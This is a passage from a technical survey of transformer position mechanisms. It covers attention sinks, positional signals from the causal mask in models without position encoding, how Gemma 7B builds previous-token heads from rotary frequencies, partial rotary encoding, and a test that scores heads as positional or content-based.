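Researchers still disagree about how text length affects sinks. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on 128-token contexts and many in those trained on longer ones, as their mixing argument predicts. Sun and colleagues found that raising the maximum length from 256 to 4,096 tokens made little difference. When they trained only on predictions at positions from 1,024 onwards, the share of sink heads fell from 46% to 13% and perplexity stayed the same. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when making predictions from nearby words. Their findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that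 long contexts make sinks necessary.

Heavy attention to one token can also carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports that some sinks in image models have values near zero, while others have ordinary values and add the same vector to many positions. Gating removed the first kind but made the second more common. Three of the early heads that Adler and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small resemble the second kind, since they write position information by attending mostly to the first token.

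## What the causal mask alone reveals about position

A transformer with a causal mask can determine the positions of its tokens even without position vectors, rotary encoding or a distance bias. The mask lets the token at position i attend to exactly i tokens, including itself, and a head can encode this number in its output.

### A signal that fades as 1/i

Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that one layer of a NoPE model is enough to recover every position. Their construction assumes that each text begins with a special start token:

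1. Every token has the same key, so a head at position i gives each available token a weight of 1/i.
2. The value is 1 at the start token and 0 everywhere else.
3. The head therefore writes the number 1/i to an unused dimension of the residual stream.
4. The MLP, if it is wide enough, converts 1/i into i.

The signal is strong near the start of a text and very coarse further on.

| Position i | Signal 1/i | Change at the next position |
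|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |

Converting the signal back into a position i multiplies any error in the signal by about i². At position 500, an error of 0.00001 shifts the estimate by 2.5 positions.

The construction fails without a distinct start token. If the text repeats a single token, for example, the head's output is the same at every position. *Universality and Generalization of Causal Transformers Across Context Lengths* (2026) proves that if nothing marks the start, the mask, the text's length and position information in the scores are together not enough to reveal position in general.

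Ordinary text contains different tokens, which provide two further signals. One is the length of an average, because the average of i unrelated vectors of length 1 has a length of about 1/√i, or 0.32 at position 10 and 0.1 at position 100. *'Recency bias' in an induction head*, a post on a two-layer model without MLPs, suggests that this is why the model's induction head prefers recent tokens. The preference remained after the position vectors were removed and seven of the eight first-layer heads were switched off. The post does not explain how shorter vectors lead to higher scores, and its texts began with a start token, so the 1/i signal may also have contributed.

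The other signal is similarity between neighbours, which Zuo and colleagues (2025) describe in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*. If a head attends evenly, its outputs at nearby positions average mostly the same tokens. For unrelated tokens, the cosine similarity between the outputs at positions i and i − d is about

√((i − d) / i)

The similarity is 0.95 for positions 10 and 9, and 0.71 for positions 10 and 5, so a later head that gives similar vectors high scores would favour nearby tokens. But positions 1,000 and 990 have a similarity of 0.995, so this signal also weakens later in the sequence.

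### Models trained without position encodings

*Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) showed that models without position encoding (NoPE) can predict text almost as well as models with it. At 1.3 billion parameters, the NoPE model had a perplexity of 13.10, compared with 13.05 for learned position vectors, 12.93 for sinusoids and 12.51 for ALiBi. This depended on the causal mask. Models without the mask, trained like BERT to fill in missing words, had a perplexity of 147 without position encoding and about 4 with it.

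By the middle layers, small classifiers trained to predict a token's position from the residual stream worked about as well on the NoPE model as on the model with learned position vectors. They became less precise further into the text. Shuffling the tokens before a randomly chosen one raised the NoPE model's loss from about 4 to about 11. The model therefore relies on order, but a causal model can be sensitive to order without counting positions.

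In *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models Without Positional Embeddings* (2023), Chi and colleagues predicted position from a causal model with random, untrained weights, and did so more accurately when the model had more layers. A classifier that successfully predicts position therefore does not show that training created the position code.

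Kazemnejad and colleagues compared NoPE with four position encodings on ten small tasks, usually training on lengths up to 20 and testing on lengths up to 40. On the longer inputs, NoPE matched or outperformed the best encoding, T5's distance bias. Its attention patterns were closest to those of the T5-style models, so the researchers suggested that NoPE models learn relative position. However, they compared only the most similar pair of heads in each layer, so one matching pair could make two models look alike.

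Later work has been less favourable to NoPE. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) argues that a model can do less with 1/i than with learned position vectors. It also notes that Kazemnejad and colleagues' tests put models with position vectors at a disadvantage, because the vectors for later positions were never trained. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025), a rotary model outperformed a NoPE model throughout training on 16 billion tokens. Heads that attend to the current or previous token also developed more slowly without a positional encoding.

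NoPE layers are in use again, combined with layers of another kind. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*, Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) studied models that alternate NoPE layers with sliding-window layers, in which each token attends only to the last w tokens. If attention within the window is even, the similarity between outputs d places apart is about 1 − d/w wherever they are in the text, so the signal does not fade in long texts. In trained models with up to about 350 million parameters, the NoPE layers gave nearby tokens higher scores. Most of these models used rotary encoding inside the windows, but the effect also appeared without it. Kimi K3, a large 2026 model, alternates NoPE layers with gated linear layers, which mix recent tokens in a similar way.

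### Why one head cannot find the previous token

A single NoPE head in the first layer cannot reliably attend to the previous token. Suppose a text consists of a start token followed by "had had". Both copies of "had" have the same embedding and therefore the same key. For the query at the second copy, they have the same score s. If the start token's score is s_0 (after division by √d), each copy receives

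1 / (2 + e^(s_0 − s))

This is always less than one half. Larger weights do not help, because they change both copies' scores equally. The head cannot single out the current token either.

This impossibility result does not contradict Kazemnejad and colleagues' theorem, because a second layer can break the tie. The averaging head in the first layer writes 1/2 at the first "had" and 1/3 at the second, so their vectors now differ. Suppose the MLP uses these numbers to write both i and i² to the residual stream. A second-layer head can then have the query (2(i − 1), −1) and the key (j, j²), which give the score

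2(i − 1)j − j² = (i − 1)² − (j − i + 1)²

The first term on the right is the same for every key, so the softmax cancels it. The second term makes the score highest at j = i − 1 and lower by 1 at the positions on either side. Multiplying the scores by 10 produces a sharp previous-token head. But the head needs an accurate estimate of i, because an error of one place moves its attention to the wrong token. Such errors are likely in long texts, where 1/i differs very little between neighboring positions.

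### The acronym circuit in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has position vectors but tolerates heavy blurring of them. The circuit in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* is more direct evidence that some of the model's heads rely on a signal from the causal mask.

García-Carrasco and colleagues wrote 800 prompts such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (", which the model should continue with W, V and Z. Each word consists of two tokens, its initial and the rest. The acronyms are rare, so the model probably had not memorised them. On average, it gave the correct letter about nine times the probability of the most likely wrong letter.

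To find the circuit, they patched in activations from prompts with a different current word, different earlier words or different acronym letters so far. They identified eight heads:

| Heads | Role |
|---|---|
| L8H11, L9H9, L10H10, L11H4 | "Letter movers", which copy the initial of the word whose letter comes next |
| L1H0, L2H2, L4H11 | Carry information from one word's initial to the next |
| L5H8 | Helps to bring that information to the position where the model makes its prediction |

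They then replaced the output of each head with its average over the prompts and restored the eight heads one at a time. With every head averaged, the model favoured a wrong letter. Restoring L8H11 alone moved the correct third letter's raw output score from about 1 below that of the highest-scoring wrong letter to 2 above it. With all eight restored, the model did at least as well as before.

The eight heads are therefore enough to select and copy the letters, but they may not compute position on their own. All the prompts have the same layout, so the averaged outputs of the other 136 heads can still carry position information.

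The first letter gives the best test of position because the model has to pick the first of three initials without any earlier letters of the acronym to guide it. Since swapping the position vectors of the first and third initials hardly affects L8H11, García-Carrasco and colleagues tested the signal from the start token. The start token is at position 1, the first initial is at position 3, and the third is at position 7. A head that attends evenly would give the start token 1/3 of its attention from the first initial and 1/7 from the third.

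They exchanged these two attention weights in each head, selected the heads where this reduced performance by at least 1%, and then exchanged the weights in all of those heads at once. When they combined this with the swap of position vectors, the model's average first prediction changed from the first word's initial to the third word's. Most of the change in L8H11's attention came from exchanging the weights.

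Swapping the initials' position vectors had only a weak effect, which supports the idea that the signal comes from the causal mask. If the earlier heads had used those vectors to decide how much to attend to the start token, swapping them should have had a similar effect to swapping the attention weights.

The experiment has weaknesses. García-Carrasco and colleagues chose the heads because the exchange did harm, which makes a large combined effect more likely. Exchanging only two weights also means that the rows no longer sum to one. Only the exchange between the first and third initials had much effect. A simple 1/i code should have produced a clear effect for the first and second initials too, because with even attention that exchange would change each weight by 0.13, compared with 0.19 for the first and third.

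### Absolute position in rotary models

Rotary encoding makes scores depend on distance, but the mask can still introduce absolute position. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point to the denominator of the softmax. If a head's score is some function f of distance alone, its attention weight is

a_ij = exp(f(i − j)) / Σ_(d=0…i−1) exp(f(d))

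The numerator depends only on distance, but the sum in the denominator gains a term at each new position. If f is constant, the weight is again 1/i. If exp(f) halves with each step back, the current token receives 100% of the attention at position 1, 67% at position 2, 57% at position 3 and almost exactly 50% from position 10 onwards. A head that strongly favours recent tokens therefore reveals absolute position only near the start of a text.

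Ruscio and colleagues fitted the attention scores of three rotary models with a separate value for each distance between tokens, then measured how much more variance they could explain by adding absolute position. The average gain was less than 2 percentage points. It was 25 to 31 points for queries among the first five tokens, but less than 2 points for queries after the first 25.

Removing the causal mask from the trained models cut the average gain by 65% in Llama 3.2 3B, 88% in Mistral 7B and 91% in Qwen 2.5 3B. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the lost gain to the softmax denominator and the remaining gain to position information in the residual stream. This division is doubtful because they measured scores, which a head computes before the softmax, so the denominator cannot affect scores in its own layer. It can affect scores in later layers only by changing what the head writes to the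 residual stream. The experiment therefore supports the mask as a source of absolute position but does not separate the two routes. Removing the mask also puts the models in a condition that did not occur in training.

With the mask removed, the start token accounted for part of the remaining gain in Llama. Replacing its embedding with another token's reduced the gain at the first five positions by 40%. However, replacing the first position's vector at every layer increased the gain by 28%. Ruscio and colleagues attribute this increase to variation between texts that the replacement introduced.

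### How depth favours early tokens

The mask also affects which tokens have the most influence. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tracks how much each input token contributes to later vectors as attention layers accumulate. With three tokens and heads that attend evenly, the first token contributes 33% of the third token's vector after one layer. In the second layer, the third token attends to vectors that already contain some of the first token, so the share rises to 61%. After three layers it is 79%.

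Wu and colleagues prove that the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added, provided that the weights stay within certain bounds. The softmax never gives an available token exactly zero weight, so every layer passes on more of the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so no other token dilutes it.

A preference for nearby tokens works against this trend. With an ALiBi-style penalty of m per token, the most influential token after t layers is about t / (e^m − 1) places back. For ten layers, this is about 95 places if m is 0.1 and about 6 if m is 1.

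In tests of the theory, small attention-only networks had to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. Deeper networks favoured early items more, whether they had no positional encoding, a distance penalty or rotary encoding. In another test, the answer in the training data was always at the first or last item. Two-layer networks with sinusoidal or rotary encoding learned to favour both ends, while a causal network without positional encoding learned to favour only the first item.

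Wu and colleagues conclude that the causal mask creates a bias towards early tokens, and they reject Kazemnejad and colleagues' proposal that it simulates a position encoding. But they tested networks with no MLP between attention layers, on sequences with no special start token. The proposed construction needs both the MLP and the start token, so the experiment does not rule it out in ordinary transformers.

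The theorem also leaves out residual connections, which carry each token's own vector forward unchanged. In the three-token example, if attention supplies only a tenth of each layer's result, the first token's share after three layers is 10% instead of 79%. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* proves that the first token need not take over if the fraction supplied by attention shrinks fast enough with depth that the sum of these fractions over all layers is finite. If the fraction stays fixed above zero, the first token still takes over eventually, but a real model may have too few layers for this to happen.

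With residual connections included, the theory predicts that early and recent tokens often have more influence than those in the middle. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance between its predictions and the measured influence of input tokens was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for Wu and colleagues' version.

In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) measured how much the prediction depends on the vector at each position in a given layer. In GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama 3 8B, the most recent positions became more important with depth, while the earliest became less so. This seems to be the opposite of Wu and colleagues' trend. But after the last layer, only the final position's vector produces the prediction, so by this measure all the importance must end up at the most recent position. That vector can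 still contain a great deal of information from the first token.

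## How Gemma 7B builds positional heads from rotary encoding

Without a position encoding, a single head in the first layer cannot reliably attend to the previous token. Gemma 7B, an open model that Google released in 2024, has a first-layer head that does this. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) traces this ability to the model's rotary encoding, which rotates each pair of dimensions in the queries and keys by an angle proportional to the token's position.

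### Which frequencies the heads use

Each head in Gemma 7B has 256 dimensions, so rotary encoding splits its queries and keys into 128 pairs of dimensions. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian. A head's score is the sum of the 128 pairs' contributions. To estimate how much each pair matters, Barbero and colleagues measured the average length of its part of the query and its part of the key over ten Shakespeare quotations.

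By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of the two lengths limits the pair's contribution:

|contribution| ≤ |q| |k|

This is only an upper limit, because the contribution also depends on the angle between the two vectors, and long vectors at right angles contribute nothing. A pair can also add a large amount to every key's score without changing the attention weights, because the softmax cancels anything added equally to all the scores. Slow pairs are the most likely to do this, since their contribution hardly changes from one position to the next.

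In every layer, the slow pairs had the longest vectors on average. The value vectors, which rotary encoding does not rotate, showed no such pattern, so the rotation probably causes it. The pattern was nearly the same for Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic. Llama 3.1 8B also has longer vectors in its slow pairs, although its slowest pairs turn roughly 40 times more slowly than Gemma's. In both models, the long vectors begin at a few ten-thousandths of a radian per token, which suggests that training selects pairs by their speed rather than their rank among the available frequencies.

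Fast pairs had long vectors mainly in the first and last layers. In the first layer, these vectors stood out in heads 5 and 8 of the 16, especially in the keys. Head 5 attends to the current token, and head 8 attends to the previous one. Elsewhere in Gemma, strong use of the fastest pairs was also a consistent sign of a positional head, and it marked a current-token head in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B. It is unclear why a model would learn a current-token head, since the residual stream already carries each token's own information forward. Barbero and colleagues suggest it could be a training bug.

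### Building a previous-token head

Suppose every token has the same key k, and every query is k rotated back by one step. For a pair with rotation frequency θ, one step is the angle θ.

1. Rotary encoding turns the key at position j forward by jθ.
2. It turns the query at position i forward by iθ. The query started one step behind, so it ends up (i − 1)θ ahead of the original key.
3. The query and key therefore point the same way when j = i − 1.

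The pair's contribution to the dot product is

|k|² cos((i − 1 − j)θ)

A head that matches sinusoidal position vectors also has scores that follow a cosine of this form, but the rotary head needs no position information in the residual stream. Without the backward turn, the rotary head's scores peak at the current token instead.

The table gives the cosine at several distances from the target, for the fastest pair alone and averaged over Gemma 7B's eight fastest pairs, assuming their vectors have equal length.

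| Places from the target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest pair (1 radian per token) | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | 0.96 | −0.15 | 0.9998 |
| Average of the eight fastest | 1 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.66 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.03 |

With one rotary pair, the score drops steeply over three places, then rises again. Six steps rotate the pair by almost a full turn, so a token six places before the target scores 0.96, against 1 for the target. Forty-four steps are almost exactly seven turns, so a token forty-four places before the target scores nearly the same as the target. After division by √d, the scores would need a scale of about 64,000 for the target to lead that token by 10.

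Adding more frequencies weakens these unwanted peaks, as it does with sinusoidal position vectors. With eight pairs, the tokens 6 and 44 places away no longer score close to the target. The next-highest score in the table is now 0.70, for the target's immediate neighbour, and a scale of about 33 puts the target at least 10 above every other distance shown.

Barbero and colleagues prove that, for any maximum text length, a rotary head can put arbitrarily close to 100% of its weight on the previous token (or the current one). Because 2π is irrational, a pair that turns by 1 radian per token never returns to exactly the same angle after a whole number of tokens, so the target always has the highest score. Lengthening the query and key vectors increases the gap between that score and the others, which brings the target's weight closer to 100%.

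The proof needs only one frequency, but it allows vectors of any length. At 1 radian per token, the rotation over 710 tokens is within 0.00006 radians of 113 full turns, so a lead of 10 over a token that far away would need a scale of more than five billion. Using several frequencies makes the construction practical. In Gemma's last-layer current-token head, attention is sharp even though no pair's vectors are longer than about 10.

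### How closely Gemma follows the construction

To compare Gemma's heads with the construction, Barbero and colleagues divided the product of the full query and key lengths by √d. A score reaches this limit only if the rotated query and key point in exactly the same direction. They reported scores for a few tokens of text:

| Head | Target's score as a share of the limit |
|---|---|
| Current-token head, first layer | about 70–80% |
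| Current-token head, last layer | about 80–90% |
| Previous-token head, first layer | 18–45% |

The current-token heads fit well. The previous-token head fits only loosely, although random vectors with 256 dimensions would typically reach only about 6%. Barbero and colleagues attribute the looser fit to the head having to learn a different backward turn for each pair, which is harder. Slow pairs could also contribute, since they add length to the vectors but do little to separate neighbouring tokens, so the head gains little by aligning them. The head still works well. For all seven tokens that Barbero and colleagues reported, the previous token scored more than 10 higher than the current one.

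The construction also needs every token to have nearly the same key, although keys are computed from vectors that differ between tokens. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied how Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B achieve this. They selected heads that gave at least 10% of their attention, on average, to the token at one fixed distance, between 0 and 4 tokens back. In these heads, the queries or the keys (or both) were almost parallel before rotation, with a single direction accounting for more than 90% of their squared length on average.

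In Gemma's first layer, the near-identical vectors come from the token embeddings, which all lie at roughly the same angle to a common axis. The head's weights pick out the component along this axis, which hardly varies, and suppress most of what distinguishes tokens. Qwen's heads rely on large bias vectors instead. Both kinds of head should work on any text. When Cheng and colleagues gave the models random tokens, most of the heads kept more than half of their attention at the preferred distance.

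Cheng and colleagues also tested the frequencies directly. They left about a tenth of the pairs unrotated at a time and recomputed the attention weights. In all three models, the positional pattern weakened most when the unrotated pairs were fast and least when they were slow. This is stronger evidence than vector lengths because it shows how the rotation affects attention. They did not measure the effect on the models' predictions.

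### Does attention have to fade with distance?

The decay that Su and colleagues attributed to rotary encoding appears when queries and keys point the same way before rotation. Each pair of coordinates then contributes most to the dot product at distance zero, so rotation can only lower the total. Barbero and colleagues reproduced the decay with queries and keys made entirely of ones. The decay disappeared when they used random vectors, even with the same random query and the same random key at every position.

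They also prove that for any query and any distance r, there is a key that makes the score highest at distance r. The key is the query turned forward by r steps in every pair, which generalises the previous-token construction. In the trained model Qwen2.5 7B, Cheng and colleagues found heads of this kind whose attention peaks more than 500 tokens back, although the average weight on such distant peaks was only around 0.001.

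The result for random vectors is less informative about trained models. When queries and keys are random and independent, their expected score is zero at every distance, including distance zero, so it cannot decay. Heads in trained models often have aligned queries and keys, and Gemma's current-token heads are a clear example. Rotary encoding therefore allows scores to decay with distance but, unlike ALiBi's distance penalty, does not force them to.

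### A head that combines content and position

Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, which uses the start token as a sink, responds to an apostrophe only if it is the previous token. In "I'm", which the model splits into three tokens, the head attends from "m" to the apostrophe. An apostrophe in the previous position scores about 7, the start token about 2, and other tokens between roughly 0 and −12. The apostrophe therefore gets about 150 times as much attention weight as the start token.

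Barbero and colleagues attribute the two behaviours to different frequencies. The fast pairs respond to an apostrophe one place back but not to one further away. A slow pair, number 119 of the 128, makes the start token the default. For an ordinary query, this pair contributes 24.9 to the start token's dot product and −85.5 to every other token's. After division by √256, the difference is 6.9, which is enough on its own to give the start token about 1,000 times the weight of any other. The pair lowers the other tokens' scores by the same amount, so it doesn't change their weights relative to one another.

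This pair turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, or roughly a quarter turn over Gemma's 8,000-token context. Putting the reported vectors into the rotary formula shows that the pair still favours the start token at that distance. At around 12,000 tokens, it would begin to favour ordinary tokens instead, and the default would start to fail unless other pairs compensated.

The explanation is based on the head's vectors and scores. Barbero and colleagues did not switch off the rotation in either group of pairs to check whether the matching behaviour disappeared.

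### What the slow frequencies are for

Barbero and colleagues suspect that slow pairs mostly carry meaning. A pair that hardly turns can match a query to a key in nearly the same way at any distance, as the apostrophe head's slow pair does. But they prove that a head with a single rotating pair cannot do this in texts of unlimited length. Over a long enough text, the pair's rotation comes close to every angle, so at some distances the target's contribution is negative while another token's is positive.

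The proof does not cover real heads, which have many pairs. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) derives limits for a whole head with any fixed query and key. A head has to trade stable matching of content against the ability to distinguish neighbouring positions, and doing both becomes harder as the context gets longer.

This offers a new explanation for a common change to rotary encoding, which is to raise the base, the number that sets the slowest frequency. Llama 3 raised it from the usual 10,000 to 500,000. Barbero and colleagues argue that a higher base keeps slow pairs aligned over long distances, whereas the usual justification was that it makes attention decay more slowly. With a base of 10,000, the slowest pair makes about two full turns over Llama's 128,000-token context, compared with about 1/25 of a turn at 500,000. *CoPE* (2026) instead emphasises that slow pairs don't complete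 a turn during training, so longer texts produce angles that didn't occur in training.

In *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026) dispute the division between fast pairs for position and slow pairs for meaning. A slow pair also changes the score with distance, but more gradually, so it can carry coarse information about position. The cosine for a pair with frequency θ falls until the distance reaches π/θ, then rises. So if the relevant tokens lie up to W places away, π/W is the highest frequency at which a pair can put all those distances in order.

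To test this, they trained a small model to predict the number 16 places back in sequences of noisy numbers whose underlying value stayed constant within each block. As they increased the block length B from 32 to 2,048, the model shifted to slower frequencies, averaging about 3.02/B, close to the predicted π/B. The task never changed, so the shift came from how far information persisted in the data. Models trained on mathematics problems with more steps, and so with longer dependencies, also used slower frequencies.

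Wu and colleagues calculate frequency use from the attention score, and they present this as more direct than measuring vector lengths. For each pair of tokens, their measure equals |q|²|k|², the square of the Cauchy–Schwarz limit, so it too can count contributions that cancel in the softmax. Their experiments show that the data can lead a model to use slow frequencies for positional reasons, but they don't show that Gemma's slow-frequency pairs work this way.

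### Training without the slowest rotations

If slow pairs mainly match content, a model should do at least as well without rotating them. Barbero and colleagues call this design p-RoPE, where p is the fraction of pairs that rotate, starting with the fastest. The other pairs stay in the head unrotated. Setting p to 1 gives standard rotary encoding, and setting it to 0 gives no position encoding.

Versions of Gemma 2B were trained from scratch on Wikipedia and on FlanV2, a collection of instructions and answers, using sequences of 8,192 tokens. The table gives their perplexity (lower is better) on held-out text.

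| Encoding | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| No position encoding | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |
| Standard rotary, base 10,000 | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| Standard rotary, base 500,000 | 4.4485 | 6.4593 |
| Slowest quarter unrotated | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| Fastest quarter unrotated | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Slowest three quarters unrotated | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |

The model in which the slowest quarter of the pairs did not rotate had the lowest perplexity on both datasets. The fastest pair in that quarter would have turned by about 8 radians over the full context, more than a complete turn, so those rotations were evidently unnecessary at this length. According to *LeRoPE* (2026), later work found that trained models also lose little when the lowest-frequency pairs stop rotating at inference, without retraining.

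The improvement is small, though, at about 0.5% on Wikipedia and practically nothing on FlanV2, and Barbero and colleagues report only one figure for each setting. Leaving the fastest quarter of pairs unrotated also gave slightly lower perplexity than standard rotary encoding on Wikipedia, but did worse on FlanV2. If positional heads need the fastest pairs, this change should have done clear harm. The retrained model may have built such heads from the next-fastest pairs, which turn by up to 0.1 radians per token, or learned a different solution. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the slowest rotations are dispensable than that the fastest are essential.

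### Partial rotation in released models

Some models already rotated only part of each query and key, including GPT-NeoX-20B in 2022 and DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. This older design usually spreads the full range of frequencies over the rotated part, whereas p-RoPE keeps only the faster ones. In Barbero and colleagues' test on Wikipedia, the older design had a perplexity of 4.4537, between those of standard rotary encoding and p-RoPE. *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?* (2026) reports that rotating as little as 10% of the dimensions can match the final loss of full rotation, depending on the model and sequence length. With much smaller fractions, training slowed and the loss sometimes jumped.

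Google raised the base in Gemma 3 (2025) but kept full rotation, then adopted p-RoPE in Gemma 4 (2026). According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most layers attend only to a window of nearby tokens and use standard rotary encoding. The remaining layers, about one in six in most versions, attend to the whole text and rotate only the fastest quarter of pairs. The *gemma4 rope* documentation for vLLM, a program for running language models, shows that the frequencies are spaced across the full head, as in p-RoPE, rather than across only the rotated part.

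In the layers that attend to the whole text, Gemma 4 rotates a smaller share of the pairs than worked best in Gemma 2B, where rotating only a quarter did worse than full rotation. The designs differ, however, because Gemma 4 keeps full rotation in its local layers. The layers that attend to the whole text use a base of 1,000,000, so even their slowest rotating pair completes a turn in about 200 tokens. They therefore lack the slow rotations that Wu and colleagues describe as a source of coarse long-range position information. If these layers need that information, they have to get it another way, for example through the causal mask.

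Saving memory is another reason for the choice. In most versions of Gemma 4, the layers that attend to the whole text reuse their keys as values. The unrotated three quarters of a key are then identical to the same part of the value, so the model can store them once. Only the rotated quarter needs a second copy, so a key and its value take the space of 1.25 vectors instead of 2. This is a saving of 37.5%, which matches the figure Google DeepMind reports. The report doesn't compare otherwise identical models with and without p-RoPE, so Gemma 4's strong results on long texts are not evidence for Barbero and colleagues' account of slow frequencies.

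### Switching off rotations in a trained model

A retrained model can find a different solution. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (*How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, 2026) instead switched off rotations in already-trained models. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens. The four rotary models in this study used a grid of 14 × 14 patches. They had no causal mask, so rotation was their only source of position information. Half of the pairs in each head rotated according to a patch's row, and the other half according to its column.

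Switching off a rotation removes its position information but leaves the head's queries, keys and values otherwise intact. When the row rotations were switched off in every layer of one model, a classifier's accuracy at predicting a patch's row from its vector fell from 65.5% to 7.8%, close to the chance level of 7.1%. Its accuracy for columns barely changed, from 62.6% to 63.4%. Switching off the column rotations had the opposite effect. Mannes and colleagues shuffled the patches' contents while keeping the positions in place, to rule out clues from the image itself.

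Rotations give only the offset between two patches, yet the classifiers could identify a patch's absolute row and column. The edge of the image seems to provide the reference point. In the fifth of the 12 layers, the classifiers were 95–100% accurate for patches at the edge but only 14–56% accurate at the centre. The start of a text serves as a similar reference point in language models with a causal mask.

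Rotary models can also rebuild lost position information. When Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six layers and restored them in the last six, the models recovered 50–71% of their spatial structure by the final layer. Spatial structure here means how closely the similarity between patches' vectors followed the distance between the patches. In four models with added position vectors, they removed about 20 features that marked bands of rows or columns. The structure did not recover, because no later layer adds the position vectors again.

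To find out which heads rebuilt the spatial structure, Mannes and colleagues kept the rotations off in one head at a time while the others recovered. In one model, doing this to head 6 lowered the recovery of row information by 5.2 percentage points and of column information by only 0.1. In another, doing it to head 2 affected column recovery by 9.3 points and row recovery by 0.9. In all three models they could test, the head that contributed most to the rebuilding also had the largest effect on image classification, lowering accuracy by 4.3 to 7.6 points. The difference was modest, since the next most important head lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 6.5 points.

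Switching off the same heads lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points when the early rotations were left intact. Switching off every rotation in one model cut its accuracy from 84.6% to 38.8%. The models therefore depend heavily on rotation, but if one head is lost, other heads can largely make up for it.

These experiments test causation more directly than measuring vector lengths in Gemma 7B does, but each "head" was a group of six heads, one from each of the last six layers, that share a number but no weights. Mannes and colleagues also chose rotations by their direction in the image rather than their speed, so the results do not show whether positional heads depend on the fastest frequencies.

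## Scoring every head as positional or content-based

Barbero and colleagues found Gemma 7B's positional heads because a few heads stood out on inspection. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues proposed a test that can rate every head in a model in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025). The test rearranges the tokens and checks whether the head's attention stays on the same positions or moves with the tokens.

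### Positional and symbolic behaviour

Let a_kj be the score that the query at the last position, n, would give to token k's vector if that vector were at position j. In the actual text, token j is at position j, so the head uses only the scores a_jj. The other values are the scores tokens would get if they were moved to different positions.

- The head acts positionally if a_kj depends only on the position j. Permuting the key vectors then leaves the score at each position unchanged.
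- The head acts symbolically, meaning by content, if a_kj depends only on the token k. Each score then moves with its token.

Both definitions describe how a head acts for a single text and query, so a head can act positionally on one text and symbolically on another. Any rotary head acts positionally on a text whose tokens all have the same key before rotation. In Gemma 7B's previous-token head, the tokens' keys before rotation are nearly the same on most texts.

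A head whose score formula contains no position term always acts symbolically. Taken literally, this makes every head in GPT-2 symbolic, even the previous-token head L4H11, because GPT-2's position information is part of each token's vector and moves with it when the vectors are rearranged. The practical version of the test avoids this problem by rearranging the text instead, which leaves the position vectors in place.

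### The exclusion theorem

A head can act both positionally and symbolically only if it gives every earlier token the same score. To see why, choose two positions j and k at random and split the difference between their scores:

a_jj − a_kk = (a_jj − a_kj) + (a_kj − a_kk)

The first bracket is the effect of replacing token j with token k at position j, which is zero for a positional head. The second is the effect of moving token k from its own position to position j, which is zero for a symbolic head. If both are always zero, all the scores are equal and attention is uniform.

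Urrutia and colleagues also prove a version for heads that are only close to both:

Var(a_jj) ≤ P + S

P is the mean squared change in a position's score when the tokens are reordered, and S is the mean squared change in a token's score when it moves. The inequality holds because the variance is half the mean squared difference between two independently chosen scores, and (x + y)² is at most 2x² + 2y². If both changes are typically about 0.1, the standard deviation of the scores is at most 0.14. A score difference of 0.14 changes an attention weight by only about 15%.

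The theorem limits the average spread of the scores, so a single score can still be far from the rest. Suppose a head scores 1,000 tokens equally, except that whichever token comes first scores 7 higher. This head is purely positional, so P is zero, and S is only about 0.1, but the first token still gets 52% of the attention. A head can therefore be nearly positional and nearly symbolic by these averages and still have a strong attention sink. The theorem also leaves out the current token's own score.

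*Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, illustrates the theorem by tracking the training of a 12-layer rotary model with one head per layer. Every head began with high scores for both positional and symbolic behaviour, because random weights give nearly uniform attention. During training, heads became clearly positional or clearly symbolic, and accuracy peaked only after they had done so.

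### Swapping blocks of text

To score real models, Urrutia and colleagues divide a text into blocks and average the attention weights within each one. They then swap two blocks and measure the averages again. If the averages are d_1 and d_2 before the swap and d′_1 and d′_2 at the same places afterwards, the scores for that swap are

positional = cos((d′_1, d′_2), (d_1, d_2))

symbolic = cos((d′_1, d′_2), (d_2, d_1))

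Here cos is the cosine similarity of the two pairs of numbers. The table gives the relative attention of the blocks "Alice likes the color Red" and "Bob likes the color Blue" in four invented cases.

| Behaviour | Before | After | Positional score | Symbolic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
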